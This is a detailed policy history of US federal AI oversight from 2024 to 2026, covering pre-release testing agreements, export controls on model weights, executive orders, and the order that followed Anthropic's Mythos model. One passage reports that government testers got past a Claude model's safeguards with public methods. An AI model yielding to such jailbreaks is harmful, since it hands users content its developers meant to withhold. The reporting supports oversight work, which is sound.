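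While the reporting rule was still a draft, the government was getting access to new models through voluntary agreements. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The institute would test the models, suggest safety improvements, and work with each company on better ways to measure and reduce risks. The agreements gave it no power to approve or delay a release.

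Before Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, the institute and its British counterpart tested the model's safeguards and its biological, cyber and software development capabilities. Using publicly known methods, the American testers got past the safeguards in most cases, and the model gave answers that it should have refused. They noted that other AI systems had the same weakness. The agreement left Anthropic to decide whether that result was acceptable, a decision that an official would have had to make in a licensing system.

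On October 24, 2024, Biden made this arrangement official policy in a national security memorandum. He made the institute the main point of contact for developers and gave it 180 days to test at least two frontier models before their release, if the companies cooperated. The tests were to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models' ability to act autonomously. If an agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would pass the finding and any recommendations to the developer.

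The memorandum also directed the National Security Agency to develop classified tests of offensive cyber capability, and gave the Department of Energy the lead on nuclear risks. Companies had a reason to take part, because they cannot fully test whether a model reveals weapons secrets that they are not allowed to know. But the memorandum consistently described testing before release as voluntary.

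### The AI Diffusion Rule

The administration went much further on exports. The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department require a license before sensitive technology leaves the country, so the department did not need an executive order on AI or a new reading of the Defense Production Act. On January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office, it issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It was an interim final rule, a type that takes effect before the agency collects public comments.

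Most of the rule concerned AI chip exports, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) also used it to add a control on the weights of advanced closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights. The control, numbered 4E091 on the department's list of restricted items, covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Executive Order 14110. The license requirement was worldwide, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025), a law firm's summary. An exception allowed many transfers to companies from the United States and close allies. For other transfers, the department would presume that it should refuse a license.

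This was full licensing, but of only one activity. The law forbade the export by default, officials decided each application under a stated policy, and a company that exported without permission faced penalties. A developer could still train a model and release it in the United States without asking anyone. It could also serve foreign customers from American data centers, because the weights stayed in the country and only the customers' questions and the model's answers crossed the border. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had long held that remote use of software, without a transfer of code or technology, is not an export. A company did need a license to copy the weights to a data center abroad, unless an exception applied.

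The control could have applied even to models trained outside the United States. The rule included a "foreign direct product" provision, which extends American export law to some items made abroad with American technology, in this case model weights produced with certain advanced chips. A foreign company could therefore have needed a US license to move its own model from one country to another.

The rule exempted open weights, because American export rules generally do not apply to information anyone can obtain, and an export license for a file on a public website would be of little use. Oddly, this meant a company needed a license to send its weights to a single data center in many countries, but not to post them online for the whole world, including China. The department accepted this partly because the best open models were still behind the best closed ones. It also exempted any closed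 model less capable than the best open model, since controlling it would protect nothing. As open models improved, more closed models would have become exempt, even if the better open model came from a Chinese company.

The rule took effect at once, but exporters had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of it and until January 15, 2026, for some provisions.

### The rescission, from May 2025 to November 2026

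On May 13, 2025, two days before the main compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and that officials would not enforce it in the meantime. The main complaints were about chips, and the license for model weights got much less attention. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported that Nvidia and other chipmakers feared the limits would push countries toward Chinese suppliers, and that the European Commission objected to giving dozens of countries "second-tier status".

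The headline was premature, because an agency cannot repeal a rule with a press release. The department published two versions of the announcement. One said it had "announced" a rescission, and the other said it had "initiated" one. Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to decide whether the announcement was itself a rule.

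GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), published a year after the announcement, accepted the department's statement that it had only begun to rescind the rule and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. But GAO concluded that the blanket policy of non-enforcement was itself a rule, because it suspended the license requirements for everyone. The Congressional Review Act therefore required the department to send the policy to Congress before it could take effect. The department argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion. GAO replied that the announcement was a definitive instruction to staff, not a draft or a request for comment.

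The department had not sent the policy to Congress, according to Pillsbury (2026), and GAO cannot force an agency to do so. The government has five years to bring a case under the Export Control Reform Act, so a company that sent controlled weights abroad was relying on future officials to honor a press release. Pillsbury advised companies to keep checking their transactions against the rule. The weights control was still in the regulations in June 2026, but the department relied on other provisions when it required a license for two of Anthropic's models that month.

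The formal repeal came on November 19, 2026, in another interim final rule. It removed 4E091, the country tiers and the foreign direct product provision for weights, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The department kept a similar provision for chips and added license requirements for chips in data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The comment period ends on January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so the department could still revise the text.

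The control list therefore no longer has an entry for AI model weights. But the department wrote the original entry under a statute that Congress has not repealed, and it could add a new one by the same fast procedure.

### Biden's last orders on AI

The day after the department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, Biden signed Executive Order 14141, on AI infrastructure. It required the Defense and Energy Departments each to find at least three sites on federal land that they could lease to companies for large AI data centers. The companies would pay the costs and arrange enough clean power to match the data centers' use.

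The leases required companies to follow security standards for their buildings, equipment and data, including model weights. Companies also had to work with the AI Safety Institute to evaluate the national security implications of models developed on the sites. Unlike the 2024 agreements, the leases made evaluation compulsory, but only for companies that wanted the land. A developer could avoid these terms by building on private land, and the order did not make a model's release depend on the result of an evaluation.

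Executive Order 14144, which Biden signed on January 16, was mainly about the government's own cybersecurity. Its strongest provisions for private companies worked through government contracts. Officials were to draft terms requiring software suppliers to submit evidence that they developed their products securely. On AI, the order started a pilot program to defend energy infrastructure, told the Defense Department to set up a program using advanced models for cyber defense, and called for research into the security of AI systems and of the code they write. Agencies also had to include flaws in AI software in their normal procedures for tracking vulnerabilities. The order placed no new duties on frontier developers that did not sell software to the government.

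## January 2025 to March 2026: revocation and the turn against regulation

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation is one line of Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which canceled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. In the opening section, Trump gave reasons for the whole list that concern diversity programs, the border, climate policy and inflation, and he did not mention AI.

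The revocation immediately ended Biden's instructions to agencies, including the one to collect reports from developers. Anything with a separate legal basis survived, such as the power to demand reports under the Defense Production Act and the AI Safety Institute's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In March 2025, Trump told Congress that the national emergency over malicious cyber activity that Barack Obama declared in 2015 remained in effect. Biden had relied on that emergency to seek reports about foreign cloud customers, so a later president could ask for those reports again without declaring a new emergency.

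Trump's list of revoked orders left out two of Biden's last orders, the ones on AI data centers and cybersecurity. This was probably deliberate, because the list included another order Biden signed on the same day as the cybersecurity order. The list also left out the October 2024 memorandum on testing frontier models, but Trump told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which to rescind.

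Three days later, Trump set out his own policy in Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The policy, a single sentence, is to preserve and extend the country's "global AI dominance" for the sake of the economy, national security and people's well-being.

The order told three White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind any action the advisers found to be an obstacle to the new policy, or propose to do so. An agency that could not finish right away had to grant every exemption the law allowed in the meantime. The advisers had little to undo for frontier developers, because the rules on reporting and cloud customers were still drafts, and the AI Diffusion Rule rested on export law. The order affected the government's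 own use of AI more. It gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and the office issued new ones in 2025. It gave the advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

### CAISI and the amended cybersecurity order

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that "these standards" would no longer limit innovators. The complaint poorly describes the institute, which could not make developers follow its standards.

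The center kept most of its earlier duties. It would still make voluntary agreements with developers, test models for risks to national security and help industry write voluntary standards. The department wanted it to focus on "demonstrable risks" and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Biden's memorandum had also called for tests of models' ability to act autonomously, which the department did not mention. CAISI would pay more attention to adversaries' AI systems, including any hidden backdoors, and would argue against foreign regulation of American technology. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name, which is fair as far as testing is concerned.

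The department also expected CAISI to work regularly with its Bureau of Industry and Security. CAISI could not block a model itself, but its findings could reach the officials who license exports.

On June 6, Trump amended Biden's cybersecurity order with Executive Order 14306, published in the Federal Register as *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025). According to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, he dropped a pilot program for using AI to defend energy infrastructure, a directive on AI security research, and a requirement that federal contractors follow minimum security practices. The rewritten section on AI also omits Biden's Defense Department program for using advanced models in cyber defense. Agencies still had to track flaws in AI software and share existing datasets for cyber defense with academic researchers.

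The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025) describes the order as moving cybersecurity duties to industry or removing them. Trump kept one requirement for companies that sell to the government. Agencies were to change purchasing rules so that, by January 2027, these vendors would have to put a federal security label on consumer internet-connected devices. The order placed no duties on frontier developers as such.

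### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, a list of recommendations for federal agencies, on July 23, 2025. The plan introduced no new laws or regulatory mandates, as Lazzarotti explains in *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan*.

Much of the plan is about removing rules. The White House claimed that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", which implies that the order had not created one. It wanted agencies to repeal regulations, guidance and agreements that unnecessarily hindered AI, and called for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's investigations and settlements. It also quoted Vice President JD Vance, who had argued in Paris that onerous regulation would unfairly benefit established companies. Opponents of Altman's licensing proposal had raised the same objection in 2023.

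In the plan, the White House took a different approach to national security. It warned that the most powerful models "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", including help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It reasoned that American companies were ahead, so the dangers in their models would show what adversaries could soon do. Testing those models would therefore give early warning of foreign threats, even if the American developers could be trusted completely.

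CAISI was to lead these tests "in partnership with frontier AI developers" and with agencies that had expertise in weapons and cyberattacks. The plan also called for hiring leading AI researchers and keeping the tests up to date. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) welcomed this section but cautioned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out.

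The White House did not explain what officials should do if a model turned out to be dangerous. The plan gave them no power to delay the model's release, and a developer could decline the test. But the plan also recommended that regulators explore using such evaluations when they apply existing law to AI, so a poor test result could eventually have legal consequences in a regulated industry.

Elsewhere in the plan, the White House was willing to impose requirements. It wanted every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, with enforcement rather than "voluntary attestation". It also called for "strong export controls on sensitive technologies", including new controls on components of chipmaking equipment. The plan therefore favored more export licensing, although it opposed "red tape" at home.

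### The July 2025 orders

Trump signed three executive orders on the day the plan came out, as the government's *AI Action Plan* website shows. One promoted exports of American AI technology. The plan proposed that the Commerce Department choose packages of hardware, models and software from industry groups, and that other agencies help sell them abroad.

Executive Order 14318 was meant to speed up federal permits for data centers. It also revoked Biden's order on AI data centers, according to the notes to the US Code on Counsel Stack, a legal database. The revocation ended Biden's instruction to require companies leasing federal land for data centers to help evaluate the models they developed there.

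The remaining order, Executive Order 14319, sets conditions for the models themselves. The Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) gives Trump's reasons, including a model that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures of them. The order lets agencies buy only large language models developed in line with two principles:

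- **Truth-seeking:** The model gives truthful answers to factual questions, puts accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledges uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality:** The model does not manipulate its answers to favor an ideology, and its developer does not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The budget office had 120 days to write guidance. After that, agencies had to put the principles into every new contract for a large language model and, where practicable, into existing contracts. If a company broke these terms and did not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency could end the contract and charge the company for removing the model.

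The guidance had to let companies show neutrality by disclosing documents such as the model's system prompt or test results. Where possible, it had to avoid requiring them to disclose the model's weights. It could also make exceptions for national security systems.

This arrangement resembles licensing in that an official decides whether a model meets certain criteria. The official has a lot of discretion, because whether an answer is "neutral" is a matter of opinion. But the order does not forbid anyone to release a model or sell it to other customers. A company whose model fails the test loses the government's business and may have to pay removal costs.

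A procurement condition can still affect private users. If a developer finds it cheaper to maintain one model for everyone, all its customers will get the version that suits the government. This effect is probably modest here, because developers can satisfy much of the neutrality requirement through disclosure and can give the model different instructions for federal users.

### The December 2025 order against state AI laws

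In the action plan, the White House had accepted that states could pass "prudent" AI laws, but wanted to steer federal money away from states with burdensome ones. Trump went further on December 11, 2025, with Executive Order 14365 (Federal Register, 2025). He argued that 50 sets of rules would be hard for startups to follow, that some states were forcing ideological bias into models, and that some were regulating beyond their borders. His example of bias was a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might make models produce false results.

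The order used several kinds of pressure:

- **Lawsuits:** The Attorney General had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with the president's policy.
- **A list of laws:** The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish an evaluation naming "onerous" state laws. It had to include any that required models to alter truthful outputs or that might unconstitutionally compel companies to disclose information.
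- **Broadband money:** States with laws on the list would lose access to certain funds from a federal broadband program, namely the money for purposes other than building networks.
- **Other grants:** Agencies had to consider whether they could limit discretionary grants to states that had no conflicting AI law or promised not to enforce one during the grant.
- **Federal standards:** The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs.

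None of these instructions canceled a state law. Under the Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, which lawyers call preemption. This applies only to the Constitution, treaties, statutes, and actions taken under a power that one of these grants. A president's statement of policy does not qualify. In the Sable pipeline case, the Justice Department could cite the Defense Production Act, but Trump's order on state AI laws named no statute that gave him a comparable power over those laws.

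The task force therefore has to show more in court than a conflict between a state law and Trump's policy. The order suggests that state laws may unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal regulations. The second argument is weak because federal agencies have issued few binding rules on AI models.

An FCC rule could override state law only if Congress had given the commission power over the subject. The action plan had pointed to the Communications Act of 1934, which would be a doubtful basis for making AI developers report on their models. The proposal is also odd because it could impose a federal reporting duty on developers less than a year after Trump revoked Biden's. A Federal Trade Commission policy statement would be weaker still, because it would explain the agency's view of the law without binding states or courts.

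The grant conditions avoid the preemption problem because a state that accepts the money keeps its law on the books. But they raise the same problem as Trump's 2017 order on grants to cities, which an appeals court struck down because Congress had not authorized the condition. The new order applied the broadband condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Even a condition that might fail in court could make a legislature that needed the money hesitate.

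Trump acknowledged that a lasting solution required Congress. He told two advisers to draft a proposal for a national AI law that would override conflicting state laws. The proposed law was to leave in place otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, states' own use of AI, and most data center matters.

### The March 2026 legislative framework

The White House released the resulting proposals on March 20, 2026, in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, calls the framework a direct follow-up to the December order. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that it covers all the topics listed in that order. Another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), points out that the framework does not bind anyone or direct agencies to regulate. Congress could adopt all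 of it, some of it or none.

The White House advised Congress against creating a new federal agency to make rules for AI. It preferred that existing agencies oversee AI in their own fields, with the help of industry-written standards. The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* endorsed this advice. If Congress followed the advice, it would not create a licensing agency like the one Altman requested in 2023 or an independent oversight body like the one Blumenthal and Hawley proposed. But it could still let an existing agency, such as the Commerce Department, license models.

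The word "licensing" appears in the framework only in the section on copyright, where the White House suggested letting copyright owners negotiate as a group for payment from AI companies.

In a short passage on frontier models, the White House said Congress should make sure that national security agencies can understand the models' capabilities and that the agencies plan how to deal with any concerns, including by consulting developers. It did not specify what those plans should contain. They could range from technical advice to restrictions on release, although restrictions would need a legal basis.

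In its case for overriding state laws, the White House argued that states should not regulate AI development because it crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. This is also a strong argument for federal regulation, and a supporter of a national licensing system could use it almost unchanged.

The White House also asked Congress to stop the government from pressuring AI companies to change content for partisan reasons, and to give Americans a way to seek redress. Such a law could give people a right they can enforce against the government, which an executive order normally does not. But that right would protect speech, and would not prevent officials from delaying a model because it was good at hacking.

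### What these documents left open

No document from these 14 months rules out federal licensing of AI models. The table shows the wording in each that comes closest to doing so.

| Document | Closest wording | Why it does not exclude licensing |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14148 | None on AI regulation | It revokes Biden's order without limiting future ones |
| Executive Order 14179 | "barriers to American AI innovation" | The phrase describes existing policies that Trump was revoking |
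| Commerce Department statement on CAISI | "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" | The phrase refers to foreign governments |
| Executive Order 14306 | None on model regulation | It deals with cybersecurity |
| AI Action Plan | Release is "fundamentally up to the developer" | The plan is not binding |
| Executive Order 14319 | "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models" | Hesitation is not a prohibition |
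| Executive Order 14365 | "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" | The order acts against state laws |
| March 2026 framework | No "new federal rulemaking body" | An existing agency could issue licenses |

The action plan has the strongest wording against licensing. It describes release as the developer's decision, which implies that the government should not require preclearance. But the White House made the remark in passing, in a section encouraging open models, and did not instruct agencies to act on it.

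The other phrases are mostly objections to excessive regulation. Most people in the administration would presumably have considered a general licensing system excessive, and a developer reading these documents in March 2026 had good reason not to expect one. But officials decide what counts as "burdensome" or "onerous", and they might judge licensing differently if a model seemed dangerous enough.

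All five executive orders also contain the standard clause that preserves agencies' legal authority, so the Commerce Department kept its power to require export licenses. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes federal AI policy as mostly a mix of voluntary testing, partnerships with industry and the use of agencies' existing authorities. Export licensing was one of those authorities, and the action plan had called for agencies to use it more.

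## April to June 2026: the Mythos model and Executive Order 14409

On April 7, 2026, less than three weeks after the White House sent its framework to Congress, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within a few weeks, the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

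One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. According to Anthropic, the model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

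Anthropic had a commercial reason to make its model sound powerful, but outsiders could check some of these claims. Anthropic described the three flaws above after the software's maintainers had fixed them. For many other flaws, it published a cryptographic fingerprint of the details so that anyone could later confirm what it had known in April. By June 2, its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

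Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. They were to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic did not plan to release the model generally, and said it needed better safeguards before it could offer models this capable to everyone.

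Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The label bars defense contractors from using Anthropic's technology, and the company sued to overturn it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Despite the lawsuit, Anthropic was discussing Mythos with federal officials when it announced the model.

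On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting at the Treasury. The bankers were already in Washington for a board meeting, and the chiefs of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo attended, OODA Loop reports. Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were defending their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Most details come from anonymous sources, but Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on Fox News, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

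### CAISI's agreements of May 2026

The government already had a way to test unreleased models through CAISI, which added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the participating developers on May 5. CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased leading models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none, which let the testers measure what a model could do instead of how reliably it refused. The agreements also allowed tests in classified settings, and staff from other agencies could take part.

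Five leading developers had agreed to government testing before Trump signed any order on the subject. NIST wrote of "voluntary product improvements" and did not mention any power to delay a release.

### The drafts and the canceled signing

The day after the CAISI announcement, Hassett described a much stricter order that the White House was studying. Models that might create vulnerabilities would reach the public only "after they’ve been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). That would have been licensing in the full sense. Two days later, Bloomberg's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) reported that the draft would not require government approval.

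Tom's Hardware mentions an earlier, unsigned draft that would have required vetting before release, and Engadget's *Trump postpones AI oversight executive order* reports that the order would originally have forced companies to share advanced models with the government. Neither article quotes the draft, and a duty to share a model would not amount to licensing. The reports are therefore weak evidence that the White House ever drafted a licensing scheme, whatever Hassett had in mind.

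Officials also disagreed about who should do the testing. In *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, Görgen (2026), a Brazilian government policy specialist, describes a struggle between the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, and the intelligence agencies. He objects to giving the work to the National Security Agency (NSA) because intelligence agencies keep their evaluations secret, whereas the FDA's decisions are open to public comment and court challenge. He says the public could end up using a model whose abilities only the NSA understood.

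The White House began briefing companies on the draft on the evening of May 19, according to *Trump’s big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* (Wendler, Nickel and colleagues, 2026). The full text soon leaked, and Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces it. Under the draft, developers could volunteer to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days. The draft postponed deciding what officials should do if they found a model dangerous, as *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (Mitchell, 2026) had reported, citing sources.

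Trump was due to sign the order on May 21, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way to Washington. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*).

Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had all contacted Trump in the preceding hours, according to a Washington Post account summarized in Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*. Sacks, a technology investor, had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March but still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers. Earlier in the week he had said he could accept the draft, though he wanted a shorter access period. Gizmodo relays a different but compatible explanation from Politico, that the ceremony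 fell through because the top chief executives couldn't come and planned to send deputies.

The critics' main arguments, and the replies of officials who supported the order, were as follows:

- **Voluntary in name only:** Companies would wait for government clearance, whatever the order said, because they feared the consequences of going ahead without it. The drafters pointed to the clause disclaiming any licensing requirement.
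- **Small updates:** Reviews could hold up even minor new versions of existing models. Officials replied that the order covered only frontier models and that minor updates would not be caught.
- **Future presidents:** A later administration could use the review system harshly. Officials replied that a later administration would not be bound by this order anyway.
- **China:** Long reviews would help China catch up. Some officials feared the opposite danger, that without reviews China could use newly released American models to attack the United States.

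The reply about future presidents is legally correct. But a later president would inherit working tests, experienced staff and developers used to submitting their models, so the critics had reason to worry that a voluntary practice could easily become mandatory. Their fear about clearance is harder to answer from the text of any order, because it concerns how companies expect officials to behave.

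AI companies disagreed about the draft. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, broadly supported it, while other companies wanted to cut the 90 days to 14, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. Trump's supporters were also split. Days before the planned signing, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had urged him to make testing mandatory.

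*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), by two law professors, defended the draft. They accepted that 90 days was a real drawback, because a developer that took part would release its model later than one that didn't. They also doubted that CAISI had enough staff, since companies had recently released six models in three months. But they argued that if the order were canceled, officials would still get access to unreleased models through private arrangements, on terms that varied from case to case. CAISI's agreements make this argument persuasive, although they did at least give testing a regular channel.

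### What the signed order changed

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, without a ceremony. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable differences from the May draft. The final order cut the maximum access period from 90 days to 30 and added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the framework's drafters had to consult. The May draft had them consult the director of NIST directly.

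Apart from the 60-day change that critics won, the signed order is almost identical to the May draft. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* called the signed version "significantly pared-back" and pointed to its clause on licensing, but the May draft contained the same clause word for word.

Most of the order is about the government's own defenses. Section 2 and the opening of section 3 set these deadlines:

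| Task | Who is responsible | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritize the defense of national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | July 2 |
| Prioritize the defense of military information systems | Secretary of War | July 2 |
| Issue directives on civilian agencies' systems and widen access to AI security tools | Secretary of Homeland Security | July 2 |
| Form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Secretary of the Treasury | July 2 |
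| Look for grant money for AI that detects vulnerabilities | White House budget office | July 2 |
| Expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | August 1 |
| Create the benchmark for frontier models and design the voluntary framework | Treasury, War and Homeland Security Departments | August 1 |

The Department of Homeland Security acts through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), whose directives bind civilian federal agencies but not private companies. CISA must also help state governments, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable models "where appropriate". The order does not require any developer to supply them.

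The clearinghouse is a response to models like Mythos, which can find software flaws faster than programmers can fix them. Anthropic had identified checking, reporting and patching as the new bottleneck. Companies also duplicate work when they scan the same software separately. The clearinghouse is to coordinate the scanning, confirm which flaws are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches. Participation is voluntary for AI companies and infrastructure operators. Frazier and Rozenshtein found it odd that the Treasury would run the clearinghouse instead of CISA or NIST, and suspected the reason was Bessent's influence on AI policy since Mythos.

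### How a model becomes covered

Section 3 directs the three departments to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The process must include a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA makes the decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.

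The order is slightly unclear about which decision that is. Read literally, the text in the Federal Register gives the NSA Director the power to set the threshold, and another clause lets developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a particular model meets it. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a law firm's summary, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) read the director's power as covering individual designations too. That reading is more practical because the NSA would run much of the classified work.

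Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so developers have no right to see the test or the threshold. Biden's computing thresholds were public, but under Trump's Executive Order 14409 a developer must either ask whether its model is covered or guess from its own tests. The order does not require developers to ask, and a designation does not by itself restrict what they can do.

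The three departments also have to design a voluntary framework that lets developers do the following:

1. Ask the government whether a model under development is covered.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The government must protect the model against leaks, theft and misuse of the developer's intellectual property.
3. Work with the government to choose "trusted partners", organizations that receive the model early so that they can improve it safely and protect critical infrastructure.

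This is close to what Anthropic had already done with Mythos, except that Anthropic had announced its own list of partners, whereas under the order officials help choose them. An organization left off the list might have to defend itself against a new kind of attack without the tool its competitors were using. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft, counted the officials' role among its drawbacks because it lets them favor some organizations over others.

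The order does not specify what happens when a test goes badly. It gives officials no power to extend the 30 days, demand changes or stop a release, and it sets no penalty for not taking part. Levi and colleagues warn that companies that do not take part could still be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources.

### What the 30 days come before

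Many reports of the signing misdescribed the access period. Fortune (2026), CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models* and Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (an NPR report) all said that the government could vet models for up to a month before their public release. The order counts the 30 days back from the developer's planned release of the model to "other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the government is the first trusted partner. Public release comes later, and the order sets no date for it.

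An example calendar shows the difference. It assumes that the agencies have the framework ready by August 1, and that a developer finishes a model at the end of that month and uses every stage. The nine days for the NSA's decision and the 30 days for trusted partners are invented.

| Date | Event | What the order says about timing |
|---|---|---|
| September 1, 2026 | The developer asks whether its model is covered | The developer chooses when to ask |
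| September 10 | The NSA Director finds that it is, and the access period begins | No deadline for the decision |
| October 10 | Trusted partners receive the model | Up to 30 days after access begins |
| November 9 | The developer releases the model to the public | Nothing |

In this example, public release comes 60 days after the access period starts. Readers who relied on the news reports would have expected the public release on October 10. Under the May draft, which counted its 90 days the same way, the partners could have waited until December 9 and the public until January 8, 2027.

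The 30-day limit also excludes the time the NSA takes to decide. The NSA would presumably need to test the model first, so the government could have the model for more than 30 days in total. A slow decision could add weeks of delay for a developer that chose to wait for it.

The framework does not have to delay a release. The 30 days are a maximum, and a developer could run its safety tests while the government ran its own. Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" for this reason, according to CyberScoop. The developer in the example could also skip the framework and release its model on September 1.

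### Criminal enforcement

Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into or damage computers, or who uses it during a break-in to commit another crime. The order names the federal laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud, but this section does not change what the law forbids.

Görgen, writing about the same section in the May draft, found it striking that users faced criminal liability while developers faced only requests. Görgen is right about the contrast, but those users were already breaking the law. The section is also somewhat relevant to developers because it mentions using AI agents to get data unlawfully. Levi and colleagues advise companies to ensure their own agents cannot enter systems without authorization.

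### First reactions

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contrasted the order with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". In a social media post on the day of the signing, the White House wrote, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", and said that such overreach would chill free speech and innovation.

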